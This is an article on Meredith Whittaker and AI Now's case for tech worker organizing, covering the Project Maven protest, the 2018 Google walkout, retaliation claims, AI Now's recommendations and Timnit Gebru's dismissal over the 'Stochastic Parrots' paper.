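# Meredith Whittaker, AI Now and the case for tech worker organizing

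## The Project Maven protest and the Google walkout, 2017 to 2019

Meredith Whittaker is the president of Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She is a leading advocate of tech worker organizing, in which employees of technology companies act together to change what their company does, through letters, walkouts, refusals to work or unions. In her view, a few large companies control AI with little to restrain them, and the people who build the systems are among the few who can restrain those companies. Other employees and campaigners have since used the same methods for a different purpose, to slow AI development because they fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Whittaker developed her argument at Google, where she helped lead two protests in 2018, one against a military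 contract and one against the company's handling of sexual harassment.

Whittaker joined Google in 2006 in an entry-level job and later founded its Open Research group. In 2017, while still at Google, she founded AI Now at New York University with Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, according to Silicon Republic. She left Google in 2019 and took over at Signal in September 2022, Fortune (2022) reported. The AI Now Institute lists her as its chief advisor.

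In labor organizing, collective action means workers pressing an employer together instead of one at a time. Its force comes from leverage, the harm workers can do to the employer by withholding their labor or leaving. A union is a standing organization workers form to bargain with an employer; the Google protesters of 2018 did not have one. Retaliation means punishing an employee, for example by demotion or dismissal, for protesting or reporting a wrong. American labor law protects employees who talk about their working conditions. Some of Google's own activists thought leaking product information was different and off limits, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune report based on interviews with 32 current and former employees. The distinction matters here because the walkout was about working conditions, while the Project Maven protest was about a product.

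### Project Maven

In April 2017 the US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, approved a project to apply AI to video from military drones, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Manson said in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* that analysts sometimes watched as little as 4 percent of it, and the Pentagon wanted software to replace human viewers.

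In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson says that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted to work with Google more than any other company. He got no response from DeepMind and made no progress with Google Brain, the company's two AI research labs, so he went to Google Cloud, which sells computing services and was looking for customers. Google Cloud was to supply the algorithms that would identify objects in the footage. Cukor also hoped it would build a map to display the results, a kind of Google Earth for war.

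Google became a subcontractor in 2017, but most of its staff learned of the work only early the next year, when an employee wrote about it without permission on the company's internal social network. Kowitt found that several senior engineers had already taken their objections to management by then. Whittaker has said that a colleague told her about the contract late in 2017 and that her organizing began then.

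Managers replied that the work was defensive. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. At a weekly all-hands meeting in March 2018, an employee who had left a Defense Department job to avoid military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, told her that being able to ask the question there gave her a powerful voice. The company also held three town halls on the ethics of AI.

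By then a group of employees had written to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter became public in April, and Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed it in full. The signatories asked Google to cancel Maven immediately, and to adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They argued that Greene's assurances ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that the military could easily turn the technology to those uses once it had it. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. They answered the point that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part by saying that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart.

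Manson's reporting supports the signatories on the main factual dispute. While researching her book, she asked someone whether the project's purpose had included targeting for weapon strikes, and the person answered, "yeah, of course".

About 3,000 employees had signed the letter when it came out, and nearly 5,000 eventually did. Whittaker later said that she wrote it, so her individual part is clearer in the Maven protest than in any other. The campaign around the letter was a group effort. Organizers made sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly meeting, counted the colleagues who quit over it, handed out stickers and made mocking memes. A few went on "interview strikes", refusing to help recruit new staff. In May the scholar Peter Asaro, writing in support of the protesters, cited a report by the technology site Gizmodo that more than a dozen employees had resigned. Engadget's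 *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) put the number at "dozens", though the lower figure has the clearer source. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, was one of those who left. She said that her work would have enabled later stages of the project.

On June 1 Greene told a staff meeting that Google would not seek a new contract when the current one expired in 2019. She said the backlash had been "terrible for the company" and that Google had taken on the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

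Six days later Google published its AI principles. Seven were objectives, among them social benefit, avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and accountability to people. There followed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
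- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google added that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018) called the company's pledge vague in the title of *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

Google gave the signatories less than their letter had asked for on both counts. The contract ran to its end, and the new policy excluded weapons, while the signatories had wanted it to exclude warfare technology. The principles might not have ruled out Maven. Google could argue that injury is not the principal purpose of software that picks out objects in video for a human to review, and the surveillance clause depended on norms that the company did not spell out. Google was also free to withdraw the pledge, and did so less than seven years later.

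### What the protest changed, and for whom

Greene's remarks are the best evidence that the employees caused the retreat, since she was the executive in charge and was explaining the decision to her own staff. Pichai played down their influence. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference later that year, explaining that he had listened to people who worked on building AI. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some of the people who objected were senior engineers. Outside academics and the press were also putting pressure on Google. Nobody can cleanly separate their influence from that of the staff, but the outside pressure largely followed from what employees had disclosed.

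Giving way also cost Google little, at least at first. Google had described Maven as a small deal, and the company was worth nearly a trillion dollars. The real sacrifice was the military business that might have followed, and nobody knows how large that would have been. The reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) judged that the backlash made Google wary of defense projects in general. If so, the protest's effect on the company was much larger than one lapsed contract. Google also risked losing engineers whom it needed for everything else. An employer in that position can be expected to yield, but this doesn't show that it would yield over a contract it could not afford to lose.

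Losing Google was little more than a setback for the Pentagon. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon took a much bigger role in producing algorithms and supplying computing power. Cukor had to persuade Palantir, a data-analysis company, to take on the map display. Its prototype grew into the Maven Smart System, which by 2026 was in use in every US combatant command and, as Manson reported, in the war against Iran. Cukor had seen Google as the world's "A team", so its departure probably slowed the project and lowered its quality somewhat. The signatories had wanted Google out of the business of war, and that was the most they could get from Google, but they had no leverage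 over the firms waiting to replace it.

One member of the Maven team thinks the delay did harm. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, he wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not held up the use of AI on drone video. Nobody can test that claim, and Kraus considers the overall effect of automated warfare on civilian deaths unclear. Still, the claim shows that the protest's opponents had a moral case as well as a commercial one.

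### The walkout of November 1, 2018

The second protest followed two news reports about Google. In August the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was working on a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Several employees resigned over it, Whittaker joined the opposition, and by the end of the year Google had reassigned everyone on the project. In late October, The New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the former head of its Android business, $90 million when he left, despite an accusation of sexual misconduct that the company found credible. Rubin said the story contained "numerous inaccuracies".

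Within days, *Google Workers Are Planning a Walkout this Week. Here’s What They’re Protesting* (Dobush, 2018) reported that more than 200 employees were planning to walk out. On Thursday, November 1, at 11:10 a.m. local time, about 100 people walked out of the Tokyo office, and others followed time zone by time zone. The usual total, 20,000 people in 50 offices or cities, is the organizers' own count, according to Engadget's *Google Walkout protest included 20,000 participants Friday* (2018). That would be about one employee in five.

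Seven people signed the essay that set out the walkout's demands: Whittaker, Erica Anderson, Amr Gaber, Tanuja Gupta, Celie O'Neil-Hart, Stephanie Parker and Claire Stapleton (*The organizers of the worldwide Google walkout have laid out their demands*, 2018). Stapleton, who worked in marketing at YouTube, has written that she called for the walkout. O'Neil-Hart spoke to reporters at the headquarters in Mountain View. Whittaker was one of the women who addressed the crowd in New York, and Refinery29 (2018) reported that she tied the harassment stories to "a pattern of unethical and thoughtless decision-making" over the past year. As one of the seven core organizers, she contributed in part by linking the walkout to Maven and Dragonfly.

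There were five demands, which CNN (2018) and the essay itself set out as follows:

1. End forced arbitration in harassment and discrimination cases. (Arbitration settles a dispute privately, out of court.) Let any worker bring a colleague or supporter to a meeting with human resources.
2. Commit to ending inequity in pay and opportunity, and give staff and contractors the data to check it by gender, race and ethnicity.
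3. Publish a report on sexual harassment at Google, with the number of claims and the size of any exit packages.
4. Create a clear process for reporting sexual misconduct safely and anonymously. The organizers' complaint was that senior managers assess the human resources staff, who therefore put management's interests first.
5. Have the chief diversity officer report directly to the chief executive, and appoint an employee representative to the board.

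Google partly met the first demand within days by ending forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims. In February 2019, after more pressure from staff, it ended forced arbitration for all employment disputes. Six months after the walkout, Kowitt counted this as the only demand the company had met. Google had also reworked its internal channels for reporting harassment, which partly met the fourth demand. It refused the board seat, which Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer and longtime activist at the company who quit soon afterward, called the biggest disappointment.

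Employee pressure explains the arbitration result better than it explains the end of Maven. The organizers objected to a specific rule, and the company changed it almost at once. The Times investigation also contributed, and the wider #MeToo movement had made such cases hard to defend. Ending arbitration exposed Google to lawsuits but left its executives with the same authority as before. One of the demands it refused, a staff seat on the board, would have given employees a share in decisions.

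Google also lost little labor to the walkout. One participant promised, in a note quoted by NPR (2018), to be back at the desk later. Pichai told staff in advance that managers would support them, and wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2018) that he understood their anger and felt it too. The chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, walked out with her team. Some organizers resented this support because they felt it turned a protest into a company picnic. Well-paid engineers were describing themselves as workers with common interests, language that was almost unheard of among such employees, according to a press analysis summarized in the Benton Institute's *Google Workers Reject Silicon Valley Individualism in Walkout*.

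### The retaliation claims

In early April 2019 Google dissolved its new outside council on AI ethics after Whittaker and other employees objected to the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On April 22 Whittaker and Stapleton sent colleagues an open letter accusing the company of retaliation. Ten others also signed the letter, and Kowitt (2019) reported its contents in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*.

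Whittaker wrote that after Google announced the end of the council, managers told her that her role would change dramatically. To stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, both at Google and at AI Now. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout, she learned that she would be demoted and lose half of the people who reported to her. She said that when she complained to human resources, her manager began ignoring her, her work went to other people, and the company told her to take medical leave although she was not sick. By her account, Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

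A Google spokesperson said, "There has been no retaliation here," and added that employees and teams regularly get new assignments as business needs change.

In that answer, Google disputed the motive but mostly not the events, which makes the matter hard to settle from outside. The timing in both cases fits the women's account, and the reversal of Stapleton's demotion suggests that the original decision was hard to defend. But neither fact proves why a manager acted, and large companies reorganize all the time. According to the ACLU's *There's a Battle Brewing at Google Over Employee Speech*, the organizers said that more than 300 colleagues sent in their own accounts of retaliation. (The ACLU, a civil liberties group, disclosed there that it is a partner of AI Now.) On May 1 employees staged a sit-in, which drew a couple of hundred people in New York.

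Stapleton left in June and Whittaker in mid-July. By then, less than nine months after the walkout, four of its seven organizers had resigned, Wired reported. Whittaker's account was that she could stay at Google only by giving up the work she cared about, while the company described an ordinary change of assignment. Under either account, she could not keep both her job and AI Now if what she wrote about the ultimatum is accurate. The company spokesperson's reported statement did not address that point.

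### The farewell note

On her last day, Whittaker explained herself in a note to colleagues, *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, which the walkout group then published. She argued that only a handful of companies, including Google, can build AI at scale, because it takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. In the ordinary pursuit of quarterly earnings, she argued, Google was gaining largely unchecked power over medicine, cities, energy and much else. She thought that its leaders did not fully understand where this was heading and had no incentive to, and that the people who already had the least power bore most of the risk from biased or harmful systems.

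She then explained why persuasion had failed. After years of offering evidence and proposals from the inside, she concluded that her presence "at the table" had more to do with the appearance of an inclusive debate than with any serious attempt to deal with the company's problems. She called ethical principles and in-house reviews a positive step, but far from enough. She responded by founding AI Now and by organizing, since "history shows that centralized power rarely concedes without collective action". She described the organizing as an experiment in whether labor action could address the ethical crisis in technology, and as urgent because there was only a short time to build in safeguards before AI became part of the infrastructure.

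Maven is decent evidence that pressure can work where argument has failed. Senior engineers had objected to the contract in private and got nowhere, but within about two months of the letter's publication Google had decided to let the contract lapse. The episode doesn't show which part of the "collective action" changed Google's mind. Few employees resigned and the interview strikes were small, while the press coverage was enormous. If embarrassment influenced Google more than the loss of labor did, the method depends on a company caring about its reputation, and Google, with its motto, cared more than most.

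Google disputed that the organizers spoke for its workforce, telling Kowitt that the activists were a small and vocal group whose opinions did not represent employees at large. Nearly 5,000 signatures was a large number, but it was around one in twenty of the workforce, and some staff supported the return to China. The walkout had much broader support. Whittaker's case doesn't strictly need a majority, though, because she was claiming that hardly anything else was restraining these companies, which could be true even if most of their employees were content.

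By December 2019 Whittaker was telling audiences that collective action had worked "where little else had", with contracts cancelled, workplace policies changed and oversight put in place, The Irish Times reported in *‘Short window’ to stop AI taking control of society, warns ex-Google employee*. The first two claims are largely fair, though one contract ran to term rather than being cancelled. There is less evidence of oversight, since Google judged its own compliance with its principles and its one outside council had collapsed after staff protests. Whittaker was more guarded with Silicon Republic that year, saying that the fight was not won and that perhaps no one ever wins such a fight for good. She said workers could build enough power to push back each time, and AI Now had already begun asking companies to protect employees who tried.

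## AI Now's argument for worker power, 2018 to 2025

AI Now made that request in December 2018, a month after the walkout. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, put forward ten recommendations on AI, and the fifth concerned technology companies' own employees. The reasons for it lie scattered through that report and through AI Now's work of the following year. Put in order, they run:

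1. Companies' internal ethics codes and boards fail to hold them to account.
2. Companies keep their projects secret, so employees are among the few people who know what a company is building.
3. Companies depend on those employees.
4. Employees therefore need rights to know what they are building, to refuse to build it, to organize and to blow the whistle.

### Ethics codes, secrecy and bargaining power

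Whittaker and colleagues thought ethics codes did some good, because a code gives staff and the public a standard for judging the company. Their complaint was about enforcement, since outsiders can compare a finished decision with the code but can't see how managers reached it or reverse it. Google, for instance, had not told the public who would oversee its AI principles. A code could also head off regulation by letting a company admit to a problem without giving up any control over it.

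AI Now cited an experiment in which researchers told engineers to consider their profession's code of ethics when making decisions, and found that their decisions did not differ from those of a control group. The experiment is weak support because it tested how a code affects individual engineers, not what a review board with real powers could do. The argument from incentives is better. Shares in Facebook and Twitter fell sharply but briefly after the companies announced more spending on security and privacy. Share prices move for many reasons, but executives who answer to shareholders will have noticed the drops.

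Whittaker (2019) told a House committee in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* that companies' marketing and public relations departments write much of what the public knows about AI. She said that many of the more troubling uses had come out through researchers, journalists and whistleblowers, and that even the workers often don't know where their technology will end up. This complicates the argument for worker power, since engineers can't warn anyone about uses they don't know of. The argument depends on a few employees knowing about any given project and the rest being able to find out if the company let them, which is why the right to know matters so much to it.

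The claim about dependence got the least attention. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that many engineers "have considerable bargaining power" and called using it for public ends a hopeful model, especially while regulation was lacking. An episode from the time of the Maven protest illustrates this better than anything in their report. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes how nine influential engineers at Google refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Google needed the air gap to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secure government work, but it did not want to alienate or work around the nine engineers, who were harder to replace than most employees of any company.

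### What AI Now asked for

The fifth recommendation of 2018 asked technology companies for:

- clear policies to accommodate and protect conscientious objectors, meaning employees who refuse on ethical grounds to work on a particular project
- a right for workers to know what they are working on
- the ability to abstain from such work without retaliation
- protection for workers who organize or raise ethical concerns, and for whistleblowing in the public interest

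In the same list, AI Now also recommended putting representatives of ordinary employees on boards of directors and increasing funding for labor organizing. Google had just refused the walkout's organizers such board representation.

The report asks companies to grant these protections themselves, even though it argues that companies don't keep promises nobody enforces. An employer can withdraw a right to refuse when an employee most needs it. Whittaker partly addressed this problem in her testimony by asking Congress to strengthen protections for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors.

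A year later, the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) made two separate recommendations about workers. The sixth recommendation said that people managed by AI, such as Amazon warehouse staff and Uber drivers, should have the right to contest "exploitative and invasive AI" and to agree collectively on safe, fair and predictable workplace standards. The harms it listed were productivity targets linked to chronic injuries, psychological stress and even death, and unpredictable algorithmic pay cuts. It argued that because unions had traditionally helped to set such standards, companies should let these workers organize without fear of retaliation. In Vice's *Workers Need to Unionize to Protect Themselves From Algorithmic Bosses*, Whittaker said that companies also wanted "plausible deniability", since they could blame the algorithm for, say, a pattern of biased hiring.

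AI Now's seventh recommendation was that the workers who build AI should have the right to know what their work is for and to challenge any harmful or unethical use of it. AI Now wanted companies to let them track where their work goes, who uses it and for what purpose, because most AI is general-purpose. A model that recognizes objects from the air can serve disaster relief or weapons targeting, and the engineer may never learn which. The 2018 version had mostly protected individuals who declined a project, but this time AI Now wanted the information to give workers the power to contest a project together.

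### Dragonfly

One test of these claims is Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google was quietly developing despite the human rights pledge in its AI principles. Most of the staff did not know about it until whistleblowers went to the press in August 2018.

Employees then demanded ethical oversight and accountability. More than 700 signed an open letter calling on Google to cancel the project, and they timed the letter to coincide with protests by the human rights group Amnesty International. Pichai described the plans as "exploratory". Google had not announced a cancellation when Whittaker and colleagues published their report that December. Six months later, Whittaker told Congress that there were "indications" Google had dropped the project after worker organizing and public outcry. The company had never explained how it reconciled the work with its principles.

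Dragonfly is strong evidence that ethics principles alone did not restrain Google, and that outsiders depended on insiders to learn about the project. It is weaker evidence that workers had leverage over the company. The 700 employees who signed the letter learned of Dragonfly from the news, so the employees whose knowledge mattered were the few who leaked it. Some staff resigned, but signing a letter doesn't withhold labor, and human rights organizations were condemning the project at the same time. Public exposure may have influenced Google as much as its need for its engineers did.

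### How workers protest, and on what grounds

Boag and colleagues looked at many more cases. They used an archive called Collective Action in Tech. Former tech workers, union organizers and a sociologist had compiled it, mainly by searching news databases for words such as "petition" or "strike" near words such as "employee". Boag and colleagues took the 139 entries up to 2021 tagged "ethics" and split those that described more than one action, which gave 150 actions. They sorted these using the political theorist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent action.

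Letters and petitions accounted for 73 of the 150, just under half. There were 13 assemblies of protest or support, 11 protest strikes and 9 cases of workers creating their own institutions, such as unions. Most of Sharp's methods appeared only a few times or never. So workers with "considerable bargaining power" mostly used it to make requests, which may be enough when the employer would lose little by agreeing. Boag and colleagues draw on the union organizer Jane McAlevey, who held that when the employer would lose a lot by agreeing, workers need a great deal of power to win, usually a credible threat by a large majority of the staff. Their study doesn't show how often letters succeed, because they did not calculate a success rate and chose the campaigns they describe at length for having worked.

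One of those campaigns is relevant to the problem Maven exposed, that other suppliers took up the work Google gave up. After the 2016 US election, 2,843 tech workers pledged not to help build databases that would identify people by religion or national origin. Until then, Twitter had been the only large technology firm to publicly oppose a registry of Muslims. Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft, IBM and others then made similar commitments, and the Trump administration did not pursue the registry. It may have had other reasons, and a company gives up little by refusing work that nobody has ordered. Still, a pledge across the whole industry leaves the customer with fewer alternative suppliers.

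Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, asked what workers think entitles them to a say at all. From more than 300 actions in the same archive between 2010 and 2020, they picked out the 25 that directly involved AI. In their model, someone identifies a harm, managers decide what to do about it, and workers turn to collective action when they think managers have dismissed the harm or done too little. Ten of the 25 actions were against particular corporate contracts. Workers relied on three grounds, sometimes on several at once:

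- **Subjection** (11 actions). The system harms the workers themselves. In 2020 British Uber drivers went to court in the Netherlands over the company's use of algorithms to fire drivers.
- **The product of one's labor** (15 actions). Workers object to how their employer uses what they made. In 2018 Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a large military cloud computing contract.
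- **Proximate knowledge** (8 actions). Workers know the system's faults because they work on it. The authors' clearest example is older than their sample: in 1986 fourteen AT&T employees and thirty other computer scientists wrote to President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defense was too error-prone to run responsibly.

AI Now's case relies heavily on what employees know, but only one of the 25 actions was based on knowledge alone. Engineers usually argued that they were responsible for what they had made, and rarely claimed to be victims of it. Ten of the eleven actions over subjection involved what Nedzhvetskaya and Tan call "trainers", the people who feed data to AI systems, fill in for them or take orders from them. The sample is small, and the archive covers mostly English-language news, with more than half of its actions at seven American companies. But the pattern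 matters for the objections to AI Now's argument, because most of those objections concern engineers.

### Whose interests, and whose mandate?

Well-paid engineers may not want what the public wants. Whittaker and colleagues described a "stark cultural divide" between engineers and the people on whom companies use AI. The walkout partly supports this concern. Its organizers had made a point of including contract workers, but Google ended forced arbitration in harassment cases only for full-time staff, according to Notes from Below's *Looking Back*, although roughly half of its workers were on contract.

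The best reply is that AI Now needs some engineers to disclose or refuse, not to represent the public. Other people can then act on what they learn, as Amnesty did over Dragonfly. There is also some evidence that engineers protest on others' behalf. In the archive that Boag and colleagues used, about half of the entries on white-collar workers were tagged "ethics", compared with 9 percent of those on blue-collar workers. That may only mean that engineers have fewer complaints of their own.

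One objection is that nobody elected these employees. It is strongest when the customer is an elected government, since the Pentagon answers to a president and Congress, while Google's engineers don't answer to voters. AI Now could reply that nobody elected Google's executives either. Its 2019 complaint was that companies too often leave decisions about how to use AI to sales departments and executives, behind confidential contracts. The rights it asked for are also modest, since an engineer who refuses a project withholds only one person's labor and the government can still hire someone else. And Whittaker and colleagues put government regulation first on their list, so they did not mean workers to replace it.

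This answer is good while workers are fairly weak but gets worse as they gain power. If engineers at every capable company could together block a military project, the engineers' defenders could no longer say that the government had other suppliers, and would have to justify the veto itself.

Most employees may also side with management. In 2019, 290 of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees signed a letter against a $479 million Army contract. In-house ethicists face similar pressure to side with management. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note that companies gain legitimacy by hiring ethicists while keeping control over how they apply their expertise.

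One person can expose a secret project, and nine could delay the air gap, but bargaining over which contracts a company accepts would take a majority. AI Now has not shown that one exists among engineers. Silence is poor evidence of agreement when people who speak up risk their careers, which is the reason for seeking protection, and nobody knows how many of the silent employees would object if it were safe. McAlevey distinguished mobilizing people who already agree from organizing, which means winning over those who don't, and few tech campaigns have had the time or structure to do much organizing.

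### From engineers to everyone AI manages

These objections are much weaker when the workers are themselves subject to the technology. A driver doesn't need a mandate from voters to dispute the software that sets the driver's pay. *Worker Power and the Voice in the AI Response Report* (2024), from Harvard's Center for Labor and Just Economy, argues that workers' ability to deal collectively with AI on the job is part of preserving "basic democratic practice".

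AI Now's 2018 report already covered the hidden labor behind AI, citing a United Nations survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small online tasks, such as labeling data, often for less than their local minimum wage. At AI Now's public symposium in October 2019, Whittaker and Crawford said that contract workers had been among the first in the industry to organize and had "carved the path". AI Now's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019) records that the final panel featured organizers of warehouse workers and drivers. One of them, Abdi Muse, had worked with warehouse staff near Minneapolis to get Amazon to negotiate and make concessions, which AI Now called a first.

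The change of emphasis has a drawback. Warehouse workers and drivers have a better claim to speak for the people AI harms, but an employer can usually replace them more easily than a senior engineer, and they seldom see how the software works. Because each worker has less leverage, they have to act in larger numbers.

AI Now continued to support engineers, and in 2021 it ran an online workshop with the group Whistleblower Aid on how tech workers can disclose wrongdoing safely. But much of its effort went into government policy. In her 2019 testimony, Whittaker had asked Congress for the protections for workers, as well as impact assessments before anyone buys or uses an AI system, limits on trade secrecy, and public disclosure of which companies' systems make decisions about consumers.

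By 2025 its leaders doubted that such proposals could succeed by themselves. That year AI Now published *Artificial Power*, a report on the AI industry. Sarah Myers West, a coauthor and co-executive director of the institute, said the push to put AI everywhere was giving technology companies new kinds of power, well beyond higher profits. Amba Kak, her coauthor and co-director, told a reporter that the institute "has been quite focused" on government policy. The reporter paraphrased her as saying it had become clear that policy work would fail unless power is built from below. Kak said people had to see AI as something "affecting people's material lives".

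In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues valued organizing especially because regulation was missing, and saw it almost as a substitute. In Kak's view, regulation won't work without organizing, and the people who have to organize are a far larger group than the staff of a few technology companies. In April 2026, the AI Now Institute published a report on nurses who find shifts through gig-work apps, warning that the companies behind the apps were lobbying states to rewrite the rules on health care staffing.

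## Timnit Gebru's firing and the dispute over extinction warnings, 2020 to 2023

AI Now's early reports dealt mostly with employees who object to what their company builds. Timnit Gebru's job at Google was to raise such objections. She and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers who studied the social harms of AI. Gebru was well known for a 2018 study with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photo was nearly perfect on white men but often wrong about Black women. In December 2020 Gebru lost her job in a dispute over a research paper.

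### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The paper was about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Google was already using one, called BERT, in its search engine. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of such models. Bender hadn't, and they decided to write a paper together.

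Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reported no new experiments. They drew on earlier findings to argue that the field should stop making models ever larger without weighing the costs. One cost was energy. An estimate they cited put the emissions from developing a single translation model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the average person causes about 5 tonnes a year. (Google researchers, including the head of research, Jeff Dean, later calculated that this estimate was nearly 90 times too high.)

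Their argument about training data has held up better. Text from the internet overrepresents some people. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. Attempts to clean the data can make this worse. The builders of another dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which probably removed a lot of writing by gay and transgender people along with the pornography. The paper recommended collecting only as much data as a developer could afford to document.

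"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its most disputed claim, that a language model sees only the form of language and so strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means governed by chance.) Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may trust text that nobody is accountable for. The paper cites a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them".

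Little of this was new. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model had discussed bias and environmental harm at some length, as Kahn (2020) noted in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to*. But Google had a lot of money at stake in the technology, since it also rented out the computing power that companies needed to run such models.

### Fired, or resigned?

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed. Dean knew about the paper by October and told Gebru he would learn from reading it. It passed internal review, and Gebru and her coauthors submitted it to a conference. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, gave Gebru until November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues.

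Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing criticisms of the paper and told him to read it to Gebru without handing it over. According to Gebru, the criticisms included that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak. Gebru wrote six pages in reply and asked how she might revise the paper. On November 30, Kacholia asked her to confirm that either the paper would be withdrawn or the Google employees' names would be removed from it.

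Gebru sent two emails the next day. In one, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. The other, printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, went to an internal list for women and allies in Google Brain. In it, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference", and to think about what pressure could come from outside. Whittaker had reached much the same conclusion about persuasion three years earlier, when she learned of Project Maven.

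On December 2 Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately. She said parts of the second email reflected behavior "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said Google had fired her, while Dean told staff that the company respected "her decision to resign".

"Fired" seems a better word than "resigned" for Gebru's departure. Google's version has some basis, because she had said she would leave if it refused her terms. But she had asked for a transition period, and Google denied her one and gave the second email as a reason, though an employer doesn't need a reason to accept a resignation.

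It is much less clear why Google objected to the paper so strongly. Dean wrote that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. The later correction of the energy estimate lends some support to his scientific complaint, although authors normally address such complaints by revising. His procedural complaint is weaker. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, who both worked on Gebru's team, write in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022) that walkout organizers pointed out that nearly half of the papers in Google's system received approval a day or less before their deadline. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Gebru had also clashed with managers repeatedly over the treatment of women and Black employees.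 Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper.

### Protest, a union and an institute

By December 4, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them at Google, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020). By December 15, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. The signatories wanted Google to explain how it had reviewed the paper and to commit to academic freedom. Gebru's former team went further, asking for apologies from Dean and Kacholia, Kacholia's removal from its chain of command, and an offer to bring Gebru back in a more senior post, according to *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020).

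Google conceded little to the protesters. Dean said he was sorry the company had not handled the matter with more sensitivity, and Google began to count progress on diversity in top executives' performance reviews. It also decided that research on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, which was roughly the opposite of what the protesters wanted. Mitchell had used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying that she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Bengio left for Apple. The conference accepted the paper and dropped Google as a sponsor. Seven people wrote the paper, but only four are named on it, including Mitchell, who appears under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

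The Alphabet Workers Union, at Google's parent company, went public on January 4, 2021, a month after Gebru's exit. Its founders cited her case, and one of them, the engineer Chewy Shaw, told PBS they wanted "a counterforce to protect workers who are speaking up". But organizers had been building the union in secret for about a year, since before the firing, according to *The Alphabet Workers Union Launches!*, an announcement from CODE-CWA, the Communications Workers of America campaign behind it. The union began with 226 signed members in a company of about 132,000, Good Morning America reported. As a minority union, it did not seek to negotiate a contract, Common Dreams (2021) explained. It could campaign and support members, but Google had no duty to bargain with it.

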